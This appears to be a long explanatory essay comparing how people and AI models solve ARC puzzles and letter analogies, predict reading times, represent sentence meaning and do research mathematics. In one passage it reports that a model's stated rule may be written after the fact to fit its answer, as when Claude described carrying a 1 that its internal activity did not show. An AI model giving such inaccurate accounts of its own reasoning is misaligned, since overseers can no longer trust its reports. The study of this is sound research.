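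People's rules more often mentioned objects and shapes, while the models' rules more often mentioned cells, rows and values. One puzzle required removing the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by colour number, and remove the first two. This fitted the examples but gave the wrong answer. Another puzzle required finding the shape at the bottom of a stack. Claude's rule was to pick the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it, which happened to work.

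With images, accuracy understated how often the models found the intended rule. Gemini stated the rule on 23.5% of problems but produced the right grid on only 5.8%, and o3 stated it on 40% but was right on 29%. Many errors came from misreading the size of the grid or the position of an object. Firestone distinguishes performance from competence, and here the same models performed above their competence in one format and below it in the other.

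### Why the models' rules differ

The comparison isn't entirely fair, because people saw colours and the models mostly saw digits. Nobody has tested whether people given digits would also find numerical shortcuts. But when o3 worked from images, 19% of the rules behind its correct answers were unintended, about the same share as with text. The digits are therefore unlikely to be the whole cause, although o3 could use Python to turn an image back into numbers.

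The text format may also make objects harder for the models to notice. In a grid 20 cells wide, the cell to the right is the next digit in the text, while the cell below comes 20 digits later. Human vision groups neighbouring squares into an object with little effort. This difference would explain why the models described cells and rows so often, but no experiment has tested that explanation.

Some evidence suggests that a model's performance depends on its training experience. In a preliminary test, Beger and colleagues replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "?" and "@", which leaves the logic of the puzzles unchanged. GPT-5.2's accuracy on the original ARC puzzles fell from 77% to 63% in one run and from 81% to 67% in another. The researchers suspect that the model had adapted to the usual digits through training on ARC puzzles. But it might also handle digits better than punctuation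 in general. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models with and without ARC puzzles.

### Whether a stated rule is the rule the model used

Beger and colleagues checked whether each grid followed the rule the model gave with it. For every model, more than 90% did, in both text and images. Agreement on wrong grids is especially useful evidence that the model used its stated rule, because a model that got its answer another way would be less likely to make the mistake that rule produces.

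But this check can't distinguish between rules that lead to the same grid. A model might also reach an answer one way and then write a rule that fits it, much as Claude described carrying a 1 when its internal activity didn't show that step. People can do this too. A model also doesn't always give the same kind of rule for a given puzzle. When the researchers ran 48 problems three times, the rule fell into the same class every time in only about 55% of cases.

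Testing a rule on more grids is a better check. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, generated 1,600 new puzzles, each with three examples and ten test grids. The best model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63% of the test grids, but every model solved all ten grids for fewer than 24% of the puzzles. A solver with the right rule should get all ten, barring slips. The models therefore often had a rule that worked on only some grids, or applied the right rule unreliably. The researchers tested only models with public weights, so the best commercial models may do better.

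The models' representations of the puzzles clustered by operation, such as recolouring, removing or moving an object, more than by concept. A puzzle about moving objects inside a frame could therefore have a similar representation to one about moving objects above a line. The models do form abstractions that apply across puzzles, but not the ones the designers used to organise the puzzles. The clusters alone don't show whether the models use the abstractions they form to find their answers.

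### Analogies with an altered alphabet

Analogies between strings of letters test the same ability in a single line. If *a b c d* changes to *a b c e*, what should *i j k l* change to? Most people answer *i j k m*. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) reported that GPT-3 matched or beat university students on many problems of this kind.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested whether that ability would hold up when the materials changed. (The journal version appeared in February 2025, according to the Santa Fe Institute.) In some problems, they moved between 2 and 20 letters to new places in the alphabet and showed the solver the reordered alphabet. If *b* and *u* swap places, for example, *b* follows *t*, so the same rule as before should change *q r s t* to *q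 r s b*. A solver who falls back on the ordinary alphabet will answer *q r s u*. In other problems, they replaced the alphabet with an invented sequence of symbols.

On the simplest problems, people averaged 75% across all the alphabets and did about equally well on each. GPT-3 averaged 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can* (2026) reports that the GPT models scored about 60% on the ordinary alphabet and that their accuracy fell most with symbols. The difference between people and GPT-3 was smaller on harder problems, where the new string also differed in some other way, such as being longer or in reverse order. People averaged 36% on these problems and GPT-3 averaged 33%.

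Lewis and Mitchell also altered digit matrices, a task that Webb and colleagues invented. A simple matrix has the rows 2 3 4, 3 4 5 and 4 5 □, and the answer is 6. In the original problems, the blank always came last. Lewis and Mitchell put it in a random position, or replaced the digits with symbols.

| Solver | Original | Blank in a random position | Symbols for digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 72% | 77% | 70% |
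| GPT-3.5 | 81% | 48% | 79% |
| GPT-4 | 81% | 48% | 79% |

The models were more accurate than people on the original problems and much less accurate when the blank moved. GPT-4 could say where the blank was, so it had not misunderstood the format. A likely explanation, which Lewis and Mitchell didn't test, is that language models learn to continue text, and when the blank comes last, the answer is the natural continuation. Replacing the digits with symbols made little difference, which counts against the idea that the models had merely memorised common patterns of digits.

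Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*. They pointed out that they had designed the digit matrices from scratch, so copying from the training data couldn't explain GPT-3's success. They attributed the failures with altered alphabets at least partly to poor counting. When GPT-4 could write and run code, it converted letters into positions in the new alphabet, worked out the differences and converted the result back into letters. It then matched or exceeded people on several types of problem.

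Lewis and Mitchell answered that the problems don't require counting, since a solver only has to see which letter comes next. GPT-4 could name the next letter in the altered alphabets every time, which weakens the counting explanation for the simplest problems. The code shows that GPT-4 could find the structure of the analogy with help, and that it reached the answer through arithmetic that people don't need.

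The best newer models handle scrambled alphabets well. In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) gave five models 1,200 problems each in a single scrambled alphabet. GPT-5.4 solved 99% of the problems when the strings used neighbouring letters and 97% when they used every second letter, which is harder. GLM-5.3 solved 59% and 30%. People in an earlier study averaged 51.5% on the harder version. So the weakness isn't inherent to language models, though some recent ones still have it. Long and colleagues didn't test the ordinary alphabet for comparison, or matrices with a moved blank.

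### Thinking time and tokens

Andrea Gregor de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues found a similarity between people and models by measuring effort instead of accuracy. Their study, published in November 2025, used seven types of problem, including arithmetic, intuitive reasoning and ARC puzzles. They measured people's response times and counted the tokens in the chains of thought of reasoning models, which are trained to work through problems step by step. The McGovern Institute's *The cost of thinking* reports that, within each type, problems that took people longer also tended to take the models more tokens. The two measures also correlated across types, with arithmetic taking the least effort and ARC puzzles the most for both people and models.

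Later studies give mixed evidence on whether models use more tokens on questions that take people longer. Longer questions take more time to read, so length alone could produce a correlation. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) found a correlation of 0.67 between length and response time, but tokens and response time still rose together after the effect of length was removed from both. In tasks with made-up words, *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) found such a link for OpenAI's o4-mini but no general match between models and people. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) reports that changing how much reasoning a model may do doesn't change how well its effort matches people's.

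Even a very strong correlation wouldn't show that people and models take the same steps. The bubble sort described earlier makes 9, 49 and 225 comparisons on lists of 4, 8 and 16 items. Merge sort needs at most 5, 17 and 49. The programs work in different ways, but the correlation between the two sets of counts is above 0.99 because both programs have more to do when the list is longer. An ARC puzzle likewise has more parts to examine than a simple sum, whatever method the solver uses.

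Some critics of the study found "no deep insights" in the match for related reasons. De Varda and colleagues replied that the match is worth explaining, and that the chain of thought can predict people's effort without faithfully recording the model's reasoning. They don't claim that people and the model follow the same steps. De Varda notes that the text often contains errors or nonsense even when the answer is right, and suspects that the real computation happens in the model's internal activity.

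Beger and colleagues found no significant correlation between the ConceptARC concepts that people found hard and those that models found hard. On puzzles about removing stray squares, people scored 89% and o3 scored 47%, while on counting puzzles people scored 61% and o3 scored 80%. These figures measure accuracy rather than effort, and 16 concepts are too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

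People and models may also differ in when they stop. According to *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026), people tend to give up on hard problems while reasoning models keep working. The theory of meta-reasoning would predict this if further thought has greater drawbacks for people than for models. Researchers could test this explanation by paying people more for correct answers or penalizing models for each token, and checking whether the difference shrinks.

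### Melanie Mitchell on testing machine cognition

Melanie Mitchell, who co-wrote both the ConceptARC study and the work on altered analogies, argues that AI systems learn and reason very differently from people. In December 2025 she gave a keynote, *On the Science of "Alien Intelligences"*, on evaluating the abilities of babies, animals and AI. It is hard to learn how any of the three solve problems by asking them, so researchers have to infer it from careful experiments.

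Mitchell set out six principles for experiments on AI systems in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026). Researchers should watch for their own tendency to see human qualities in fluent text, run control experiments, and vary the test items. They should also investigate why a system gets its results, separate performance from competence, and study its failures. As a warning, she cites Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that appeared to answer sums by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed when he couldn't see the questioner, or when the questioner didn't know the answer. The horse had been reading unconscious signals in people's faces. Mitchell compares this with an AI system that could answer questions about scientific diagrams even when researchers left the diagrams out.

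Webb and colleagues use one of these principles to dispute her conclusions. They argue that if a model fails because it counts poorly, that is a failure of performance, and the model may still be able to reason by analogy. Fedorenko calls the convergence between people and reasoning models "really quite striking", especially since developers weren't aiming for it. GPT-6 Astra's results on unfamiliar games also make it hard to argue that models succeed only on problems close to their training data. Mitchell says it is difficult even to define transfer to a new subject when a model has trained on nearly everything written about mathematics or code.

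These replies are stronger against the claim that models can't reason abstractly than against the claim that they reason differently from people. "Alien" is too strong a word for models that usually state the same rule as people, but the unintended rules and the results with moved blanks are evidence of real differences. Mitchell hopes researchers will settle such questions by examining the activity inside the networks, though she doubts anyone has yet found the right way to do it.

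## Understanding sentences

Of the tasks compared so far, reading is the closest to what language models learn in training. A model learns to predict the next word, and people also predict words as they read. People spend less time on a word they expect, and their brains respond to it less. Researchers therefore hoped that as models improved, their predictions would become more like people's. This happened for several years, but since about 2022 the predictions of the most powerful models have become less like people's.

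### What a model predicts and what a reader needs

Language models are trained mainly to predict the next token, whereas people predict as they read because it helps them understand faster. Readers remember the meaning of a text better than its wording. Someone who has just finished a chapter of a novel can usually say what the characters did and why, but can't recite a paragraph of it.

People take in words one at a time and quickly lose the exact wording. A transformer represents each word using a weighted average of its representations of the earlier words, so it can use a name from thousands of words back as directly as one from the previous line. People also connect words to things they have seen and handled. Most learn that bananas are yellow by seeing bananas, as Oh and Linzen point out in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025), whereas a network trained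 only on text has to learn it from sentences.

### Surprisal and reading times

To compare readers with models, researchers need to know how predictable each word is. They can ask people to complete a sentence such as "I purchased a ..." and count the answers, but this doesn't work for rare words. If one person in 65,536 would answer "cassowary", a study would need about that many answers to expect the word once. A language model gives a probability for every word straight away, and researchers convert it into surprisal:

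surprisal(*w*) = −log₂ *P*(*w* | the words before it)

Suppose a model gives "banana" a probability of 1/64 and "cassowary" a probability of 1/65,536. Since 64 is 2⁶ and 65,536 is 2¹⁶, their surprisals are 6 bits and 16 bits. If the tokenizer splits "cassowary" into two tokens with probabilities of 1/4,096 and 1/16, their surprisals of 12 and 4 bits also add up to 16 bits. Apart from the units, surprisal is the error *L* that training reduces, so a model that improves at its training task gives real text a lower surprisal on average.

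According to surprisal theory, every extra bit adds the same amount to the time a word takes to read. At an invented rate of 3 milliseconds per bit, people would spend 30 milliseconds longer on "cassowary" than on "banana" for this reason alone. To test the theory, researchers track readers' eyes or have people press a key to reveal each word. They then fit a formula such as

reading time = *b*₀ + *b*₁ · length + *b*₂ · rarity + *b*₃ · surprisal

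with and without the last term. The better a model's surprisal matches human reading, the more the last term improves the formula's predictions. Researchers usually include the previous one or two words as well, because a hard word can also slow down the reading of the words after it.

The approach worked even with simple predictions made by counting word pairs. In 2003, researchers found that people read a word faster when it often follows the word before it. The probability of "banana" after "a", for example, is the number of times "a banana" occurs in a large body of text, divided by the number of times "a" occurs. Neural networks can use more of the sentence, and studies up to about 2020 found that the better a network predicted the next word, the better its surprisal matched reading times.

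Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit?*, tested 17 models from three families. They measured how well each model's surprisal (how unexpected a word is, given the words before it) predicted the reading times of 181 people who read stories and 10 who read newspaper editorials. In each family, the smallest model, with about 125 million weights, predicted reading times best, and the predictions got worse with each increase in size. The larger models gave nouns, adjectives and names such low surprisal that the predicted reading times for these words were too short.

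Size was only part of the reason. Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, followed eight models with 70 million to 12 billion weights, all trained on the same text in the same order. Most matched human reading times best after about 2 billion tokens, when size made no systematic difference. By the end of training, at about 300 billion tokens, all eight matched less well, and the largest matched worst. When the researchers trained much smaller networks, the smallest also matched poorly, because they never became good enough at prediction. A network therefore needs a certain size to predict as readers do, but once it does, further training makes the match worse, and a larger network can diverge further.

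This is close to a controlled training experiment, since each network differed from its earlier versions only in how much training it had received. But the amount of text and the number of weight updates rose together, so the result doesn't separate the effect of more text from the effect of longer training.

### Too much knowledge or too exact a memory

Oh and Linzen call the newer models' predictions superhuman and give two causes, one of which is long-term memory. Someone reading "Elvis Presley was born in the city of ..." may never have learned the answer or may have forgotten it, but a large model will probably give "Tupelo" a high probability. People who don't know the answer still expect a city, so their predictions are spread over more names. Large models also memorize idioms and famous documents, sometimes after only a few exposures.

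Studies that Oh and Linzen review support this explanation, though mostly through correlations. Names such as Tupelo are among the words on which models and readers differ most. Some training on biology and physics textbooks helped models match readers who knew those subjects, but too much made the match worse. Oh and Linzen propose testing the explanation more directly by measuring how long people take to read such sentences and then asking them whether they already knew the fact.

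The other proposed cause is short-term memory. When a passage appears twice, a transformer can find the first copy and predict the second almost perfectly. *The Effect of Surprisal on Reading Times* (2024) reports that surprisal fell to nearly zero on repeated text and no longer predicted how long people took to read it. People read faster the second time, but not as fast as they would if they remembered every word.

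An exact memory may also explain why models have little trouble with some sentences that confuse people. In "The old man the boat", "man" is the verb, and readers often have to start again. In "The rat the cat the dog chased loved ate the malt", they lose track of who ate the malt. They may accept "The keys on the table is rusty" because "table" is close to the verb. Language models make this last mistake much less often, and their surprisal, a measure of how unexpected each word is, greatly underestimates how much the other two sentences slow people down. Oh and Linzen suggest that a transformer can keep several readings of a sentence open and look up many earlier words at once.

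### Limiting a model's memory

If exact memory is the problem, limiting it should make a model read more like a person. In *Context Limitations Make Neural Language Models More Human-Like*, Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2022) found that their models simulated human reading better when they could use less of the preceding text.

*Using LMs to Model the Effects of Context and Coreference* (2026) complicates this result. Kajikawa, Ai and colleagues gave GPT-2 models between 1 and 1,023 tokens of context and compared their surprisal with four large collections of reading times. In most comparisons, the match between surprisal and reading times reached a small peak at 2 to 4 tokens and then declined. It improved again beyond about 20 tokens and was usually best at roughly 500 to 1,000 tokens.

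Kajikawa and colleagues suspected that long contexts help because readers keep track of people and things. After "Mary pushed Sue. The poor girl ...", most readers take the poor girl to be Sue, which narrows down what could come next. They replaced repeated mentions with pronouns in the text they gave the models, then compared the models' surprisal with the reading times of people who had read the original. This reduced the benefit of a long context by 20% to 40%, substantially more than a comparison change to the text did. Readers may forget the wording of an earlier page but still use what they learned there about Sue, so cutting off a model's context removes information that people keep.

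Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, explain the decline in larger models differently. They propose that reading times mostly reflect simple statistics about single words, word pairs and word triples. Readers typically spend less than 250 milliseconds on a word, and the brain needs at least 110 milliseconds to prepare the next eye movement. Readers therefore often decide to move on before the brain has worked out how the previous word fits into the sentence.

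In eye-tracking data from 470 people, reading times correlated best with the frequencies of single words and word pairs, and less and less with those of longer sequences. Michaelov and Levy then followed three families of language models through training. The models matched readers best at about the point when their predictions most resembled statistics for word pairs and triples, and less well as they learned more complex patterns. This held for short passages and for a whole novel. However, the match to readers and the resemblance to these statistics both rise and then fall during training, and any two curves with that shape will correlate. To show that the simple statistics cause the match, researchers would have to change how much a model relies on them while keeping the rest of its training the same.

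The two studies from 2026 conflict less than they first appear to. Michaelov and Levy's explanation would predict the small peak at 2 to 4 tokens, and they accept that longer contexts can also matter. They also note that more powerful models better predict the N400, an electrical response in the brain 300 to 500 milliseconds after a word appears. Large models may therefore resemble one stage of human reading more closely than smaller models do, even though they are worse at predicting when the eyes move on.

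### The same words in a different order

Reading times show how hard a word was to process, but little about what the reader understood. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same words but describe different events. In *When word order matters* (*eLife*, 2025), Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki used sentences like these to test whether brains and language models represent meaning in the same way.

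The researchers wrote 108 sentences in six sets of 18. One set began with "the cameraman brought the equipment to the director". Other sentences in the set added details, replaced a word or swapped the roles, as in "the director brought the cameraman to the equipment". Thirty native English speakers read each sentence up to four times in a powerful scanner that measured blood flow in small regions of the brain. (The researchers had scanned 39 people, but excluded nine for moving too much or doing badly on questions about the sentences.)

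For every pair of sentences, the researchers calculated how similar the two patterns of brain activity were and how similar a model's two representations were, then correlated the two measures. A positive correlation means that sentence pairs with more similar brain activity tend to have more similar representations in the model. The important comparisons were the 918 pairs within the same set, because those sentences share most of their words.

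They compared four kinds of model. The simplest averages the representations of a sentence's words, so it can't distinguish "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog." The second kind consists of five transformers, each turning a sentence into one list of numbers. The third represents a sentence as a graph of linked concepts. The fourth, a hybrid, sorts words by role, such as agent (who acts) and patient (who is acted on), and compares sentences role by role.

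In the hybrid, a role that both sentences contain scores 0.5 plus the similarity of the words that fill it. The verb has a weight of 3, and the agent and patient have weights of 2. When the sentence about the dog's bite is compared with itself, every role scores 1.5, and so does the weighted average. When it is compared with the sentence about the man's bite, the verb still scores 1.5. But if "dog" and "man" have an invented similarity of 0.3, the agent and patient score only 0.8 each, and the average falls to

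(3 × 1.5 + 2 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.8) / 7 = 1.1

The researchers also asked 502 other people to rate how similar the sentences were in meaning. For pairs within the same set, the correlations were as follows:

| Model | With activity in the brain's language areas | With people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the words | −0.20 | 0.44 |
| Transformers (average of five) | −0.05 | 0.64 |
| Graph | 0.05 | 0.53 |
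| Hybrid with roles | 0.07 | 0.70 |

The hybrid matched brain activity better than the transformers did, and they matched it better than the word average, as the researchers had predicted. The transformers treated sentences with swapped roles as too similar. Across all 5,778 pairs, most of which differ in vocabulary, every model had a positive correlation and the differences between models were much smaller.

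This is good evidence that these transformers' summaries of a sentence give less weight to roles than the brain does. Fodor and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show that language models fail to work out who did what to whom. When they asked GPT-4 directly how similar two sentences were, its ratings correlated with people's at 0.84, higher than any of the four models. The hybrid also relied on GPT-4 to label the roles. A language model can therefore extract this information, even if a single list of numbers taken from a transformer doesn't make it prominent.

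People's similarity ratings had almost no correlation with brain activity for these pairs, so the brain measure may reflect something other than the meaning people report. The researchers point out that different people did the two tasks, and that the raters compared sentences while the people in the scanner only read them. Even the best correlation, 0.07, is small. The sentences also had similar structures, so the result may not extend to ordinary reading.

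### Language models as predictors of brain activity

Other studies have found a much closer match. *Human brains track who did what to whom* (Dolan, 2026) describes a 2021 study in which transformers predicted nearly as much of the brain's response to sentences as any model could. As in the research on vision, the researchers fitted a weighted sum of a network's activity to the brain's responses.

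The match extends beyond English. Andrea Gregor de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues used multilingual models to predict activity in the brain's language areas in speakers of 21 languages. According to Frontier's *A shared meaning component across languages in the human brain* (2026), a formula fitted to speakers of some languages also predicted responses in speakers of others, without further fitting. Those languages have different words and sounds, so the formula must have captured something more general, which the researchers take to be meaning.

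The brain and language models may also process language in a similar order. Ariel Goldstein and colleagues recorded brain signals from people listening to a 30-minute podcast. HealthDay's *Study Finds Human Language Processing Mirrors How AI Understands Words* reports that the stages of the brain's response to each word closely matched the order of a language model's layers. Goldstein sees this as a sign that very different systems build meaning through similar steps.

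These results are compatible with those on swapped roles, because passages with different meanings in a podcast or a story nearly always use different words. A model can therefore predict much of the brain's response from vocabulary and topic, without representing roles as the brain does. Fodor and colleagues cite studies in which shuffling the words of a sentence only modestly lowered the match between model and brain, and others in which untrained transformers scored highly. Dolan also describes a 2024 reanalysis of the data behind the 2021 result. The reanalysis attributed much of the match to how researchers had divided the data for testing, and to the tendency of consecutive brain measurements to be similar.

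These objections are weaker against the work on 21 languages, because a formula that carries over to an unfamiliar language can't depend on particular words. But even a real match can only narrow down the possible mechanisms, as Murphy argues in *No country for old linguists* (2026).

### Traces of next-word training

In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues argue that we can predict where a language model will fail from the problem it was trained to solve. They expect a system that learned to predict likely text to do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood shouldn't matter.

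Researchers tested GPT-4 on a simple cipher that moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "Hello" becomes "Uryyb". Decoding follows the same rule whatever the message, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence and only 13% when it was an improbable one. In the same research, GPT-4 counted much better when the answer was 30 than when it was 29.

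Probability theory suggests how this could happen. If a model combines the evidence from the coded letters with its expectations about text, then

*P*(answer | code) ∝ *P*(code | answer) × *P*(answer)

Suppose the letters favour the right word over a more common one by 20 to 1, but the common word is 100 times as likely in that position. The odds are then 5 to 1 against the right word, so its probability is one in six. If the model works out each letter separately and the evidence from the letters rises to 10,000 to 1, the odds favour the right word by 100 to 1.

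This would explain why models that reason step by step do better. In a 2024 follow-up, McCoy and colleagues found that OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, greatly outperformed earlier models, especially on unusual versions of familiar tasks. But o1 was still more accurate, and used fewer tokens, when the answer was probable. This effect may be weaker in later models. GPT-5.4's near-perfect scores on analogies with a scrambled alphabet suggest that unfamiliar letter sequences are no longer a serious obstacle for the best models.

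People use expectations too, which is why they overlook misprints and read predictable words quickly. But someone decoding a message with a pencil and a table of letters would probably do almost as well on an improbable sentence as on a probable one. The claim that next-word training causes the difference is an inference, because McCoy and colleagues tested finished models and didn't train otherwise identical ones for a different purpose. It is still a strong inference, because it predicted the failures in advance.

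### Training on as much text as a child hears

If models differ from human readers because of the quantity of text they are trained on, models trained on far less text should be more like people. The BabyLM competition limits training to 100 million words, about 40% of which come from speech addressed to children or text suitable for them. Oh and Linzen report that networks trained on such collections learn a good deal of grammar. A model therefore doesn't need trillions of words to learn much of how sentences work, and the rest of its training text probably contributes more to its knowledge of facts and phrases than to its grammar.

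Thamma and Heilbron (2025), in *Human-like Fleeting Memory Improves Language Learning but Impairs Reading Time Prediction*, used these collections to test an old idea in cognitive science, that a poor memory helps children learn language. They trained small transformers on 10 million words, roughly what a child hears in the first two to five years, and on 100 million. Half of the networks had the usual exact memory. In the others, a word's influence faded with its distance *d*, measured in tokens:

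influence = 1 − ((*d* − *E* + 1) / (*n* − *E*))^(1/(eα))

Here *n* is the length of the context, α sets how fast the memory fades, and the nearest *E* tokens keep their full influence. If *E* is 10 and α is 2, then in an invented context of 110 tokens, a token 10 places back keeps 57% of its influence, and one 59 places back keeps 12%.

The researchers trained ten pairs of networks, giving both networks in a pair the same starting weights and the same text in the same order. They tested grammar with pairs of sentences, only one of them acceptable, and counted how often a network gave the acceptable one the higher probability. Fading memory raised the score by 1.0 percentage point after training on 10 million words and by 2.3 points after training on 100 million. It helped with tasks such as matching a verb to its subject, probably because most grammatical links are between nearby words and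 the fading directed the network towards them. Without the protected stretch of recent tokens, fading made the networks worse at predicting text, and they began to misspell words.

Yet the networks with fading memory were worse at predicting human reading times, for both stories and newspaper articles. The usual explanations, superhuman knowledge and memorisation, don't fit. The networks had seen far too little text to have superhuman knowledge, and they didn't underestimate the reading times of rare words as they would if memorisation were the cause. A network with a more human-like memory can therefore still make less human-like predictions. However, the formula only roughly imitates human forgetting, because it discards words by distance alone, while readers remember important details such as who Sue is.

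As Oh and Schuler's results would suggest, networks trained on 100 million words matched readers better than those trained on 10 million, especially for newspaper articles, so at this scale more text still makes a network more like a person. The divergence seems to begin only when a network has seen much more text than any child could hear or read.

These experiments limit a network's training text to the amount of language a child hears, but they don't reproduce a child's experience. Thamma and Heilbron's networks went through the smaller collection about 200 times and the larger one about 20 times, so each processed around 2 billion words in total. A child hears most sentences once, usually while looking at the people and things being described.

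## Research mathematics

Unlike in the earlier tasks, researchers often can't compare how an AI system and a person solved an open problem in mathematics, because nobody had solved it before the AI system did. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote that several of them could each have been the result of the year in their field. AI systems have since proved the Riemann hypothesis and other famous conjectures. To find out whether these systems do mathematics differently from people, researchers have compared published texts, asked models to reprove old theorems, and listened to mathematicians who know the problems well.

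### Published accounts of the same problems

In *AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving*, Ding (2026) compared published accounts of AI results with human papers on the same 11 problems. One problem is whether the equations for an idealised fluid can break down in finite time. Another is how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. For each problem, AI sources had reported a solution, a disproof of a conjecture or substantial progress. Ding found 58 human papers that directly addressed these problems and matched each AI account with up to five of similar length, which gave 31 comparisons.

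A computer program scored the texts on six measures. For five of them, it had learned which words and phrases distinguish two groups of other papers. To measure how fully a text explains its methods, for example, it learned to tell methods papers from announcements of results. The sixth measure, for links between fields, used 28 features of the wording, such as phrases that connect one branch of mathematics to another. Ding then calculated, for each problem,

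difference = (mean AI score − mean human score) / standard deviation of the human scores

and averaged the results over the 11 problems. If the AI accounts of one problem averaged 0.8 and the human papers 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.2, the difference would be +1.

| Measure | AI minus human | 95% interval | Same measure on complete AI texts (5 problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming to resolve the problem | +1.01 | 0.05 to 2.08 | +0.05 |
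| Connecting different fields | +0.86 | 0.17 to 1.46 | +0.58 |
| Explaining methods | −1.18 | −1.85 to −0.53 | −0.53 |
| Stating assumptions and limits | −0.72 | −1.27 to −0.19 | −0.32 |
| Raising further questions | −1.09 | −1.90 to −0.39 | −0.11 |
| Generality | −0.12 | −0.50 to 0.23 | −0.90 |

The AI accounts therefore focused more on settling the problem and connecting fields, while the human papers focused more on methods, limits and further questions. Ding found no precise difference in generality, or how far a text extends its result beyond the case at hand. No difference reversed direction when any one problem was left out.

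The last column of the table is a reason for caution. The main analysis scored structured summaries of the AI work, and complete texts were available for only five problems. When those texts were scored, using partly different models, every difference kept its direction, but the one for resolving the problem almost vanished. Of the six intervals, only the one for generality excluded zero. The 58 human papers are also unevenly spread, with 35 on two problems about fluids and only one on each of five other problems. A standard deviation can't be calculated from one paper, and Ding doesn't explain how scores for the single-paper problems were scaled.

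A larger sample would still show only how people and companies present mathematics. Published proofs, whether by humans or AI, usually leave out the failed attempts. A company announcing a solved problem has good reason to stress the solution, whereas a journal's referees may ask for methods and limits. Some of the AI accounts are papers that people wrote about AI-assisted work. The AI accounts were also chosen because they reported a solution or an advance, which may explain part of their emphasis on resolving the problem. A program trained to separate methods papers from announcements will probably give announcements a low score for methods, whether a human or an AI found the proof. Ding accepts that the texts don't reveal anyone's private thinking and that the study can't estimate what AI causes.

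### Proving Euclid's theorems again

A proof's logical structure depends less on its author's prose. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked three models to reprove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements* and compared which earlier results each proof cited. For each proposition, the model received the statement and a list of the definitions, basic assumptions and earlier propositions it could use. Claude Opus 4.6 went through the full set three times, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra once each.

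The researchers measured the overlap between two proofs by dividing the number of sources they shared by the number that either cited. If one proof cites A, B and C and another cites B, C and D, they share two of four sources and score 0.5. Opus's three runs averaged about 0.68 with one another but 0.37 with Euclid. About 40% of Opus's citations were to definitions and basic assumptions, compared with 13% of Euclid's. When Opus cited theorems, it tended to choose earlier ones than Euclid did.

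Proposition 5.18 is a clear example. It states that if *a* is to *b* as *c* is to *d*, then *a* + *b* is to *b* as *c* + *d* is to *d*. Euclid assumes the opposite and uses three earlier theorems to reach a contradiction. The AI proof goes back to the definition of proportion, under which the first two ratios are equal if, for all whole numbers *m* and *n*, *ma* is more than, equal to or less than *nb* exactly when *mc* is more than, equal to or less than *nd*. A direct check can then use the fact that

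*m*(*a* + *b*) > *nb* exactly when *ma* > (*n* − *m*)*b*

and that the same holds for *c* and *d*. The definition already guarantees that the two right-hand conditions agree when *n* is larger than *m*, so the left-hand ones agree too. The cases of "equal" and "less" work the same way. (If *n* is no larger than *m*, the left side is always true for both pairs.)

Li and colleagues call this style "building from the ground up". But the models had instructions to list everything they used, while the record of Euclid's citations leaves many definitions implicit. An AI judge found that 68% of Opus's proofs followed Euclid's route and differed only in how detailed their citations were. About 27% took a different route, and the rest had identical citations. Even when the route differed, nearly half of the sources that only Opus cited were results that Euclid's sources ultimately depend on. The models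 also varied greatly in how often they departed from Euclid's route, with Fable doing so on 34 propositions and GPT-6 Astra on 161.

Euclid is the only human in the study's comparison. He ordered his theorems to suit his own proofs, and another person working from the same list might also score 0.37 against his order. The obvious control is to give mathematicians the same list and instructions.

Formal proofs, which a computer can check line by line, show a similar pattern. A mathematician who needs the same fact five times can shorten the work by proving it once as a separate result and then citing it. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) estimates that AI-written proofs achieved 31% of the possible shortening, compared with 73% for mathlib, a large library of formal mathematics. Part of that gap may arise because people write mathlib for others to reuse.

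### An AI-generated algorithm for spanning trees

In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*. If each link in a network has a weight, a minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point. Suppose the links A–B, B–C, A–C and C–D have weights 1, 2, 3 and 4. The first three form a loop, so we can drop the heaviest, A–C, and connect every point with a total weight of 7. In a large network the loops overlap, and it is hard to find the right links without comparing too many weights.

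Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the best earlier method without random choices took time very slightly more than proportional to the size of the network. A method that makes random choices had already reached proportional time, but whether a method without them could do so had been an open question for decades.

People had found part of the answer long before. In *An Optimal Minimum Spanning Tree Algorithm*, Pettie and Ramachandran (1999) presented a method that they proved to be as fast as possible, although they didn't know how fast that was. Its running time is proportional to the number of price comparisons that the best possible method needs in the worst case. To settle the question, it was therefore enough to show that this number grows only in proportion to the number of links, ignoring all other calculation.

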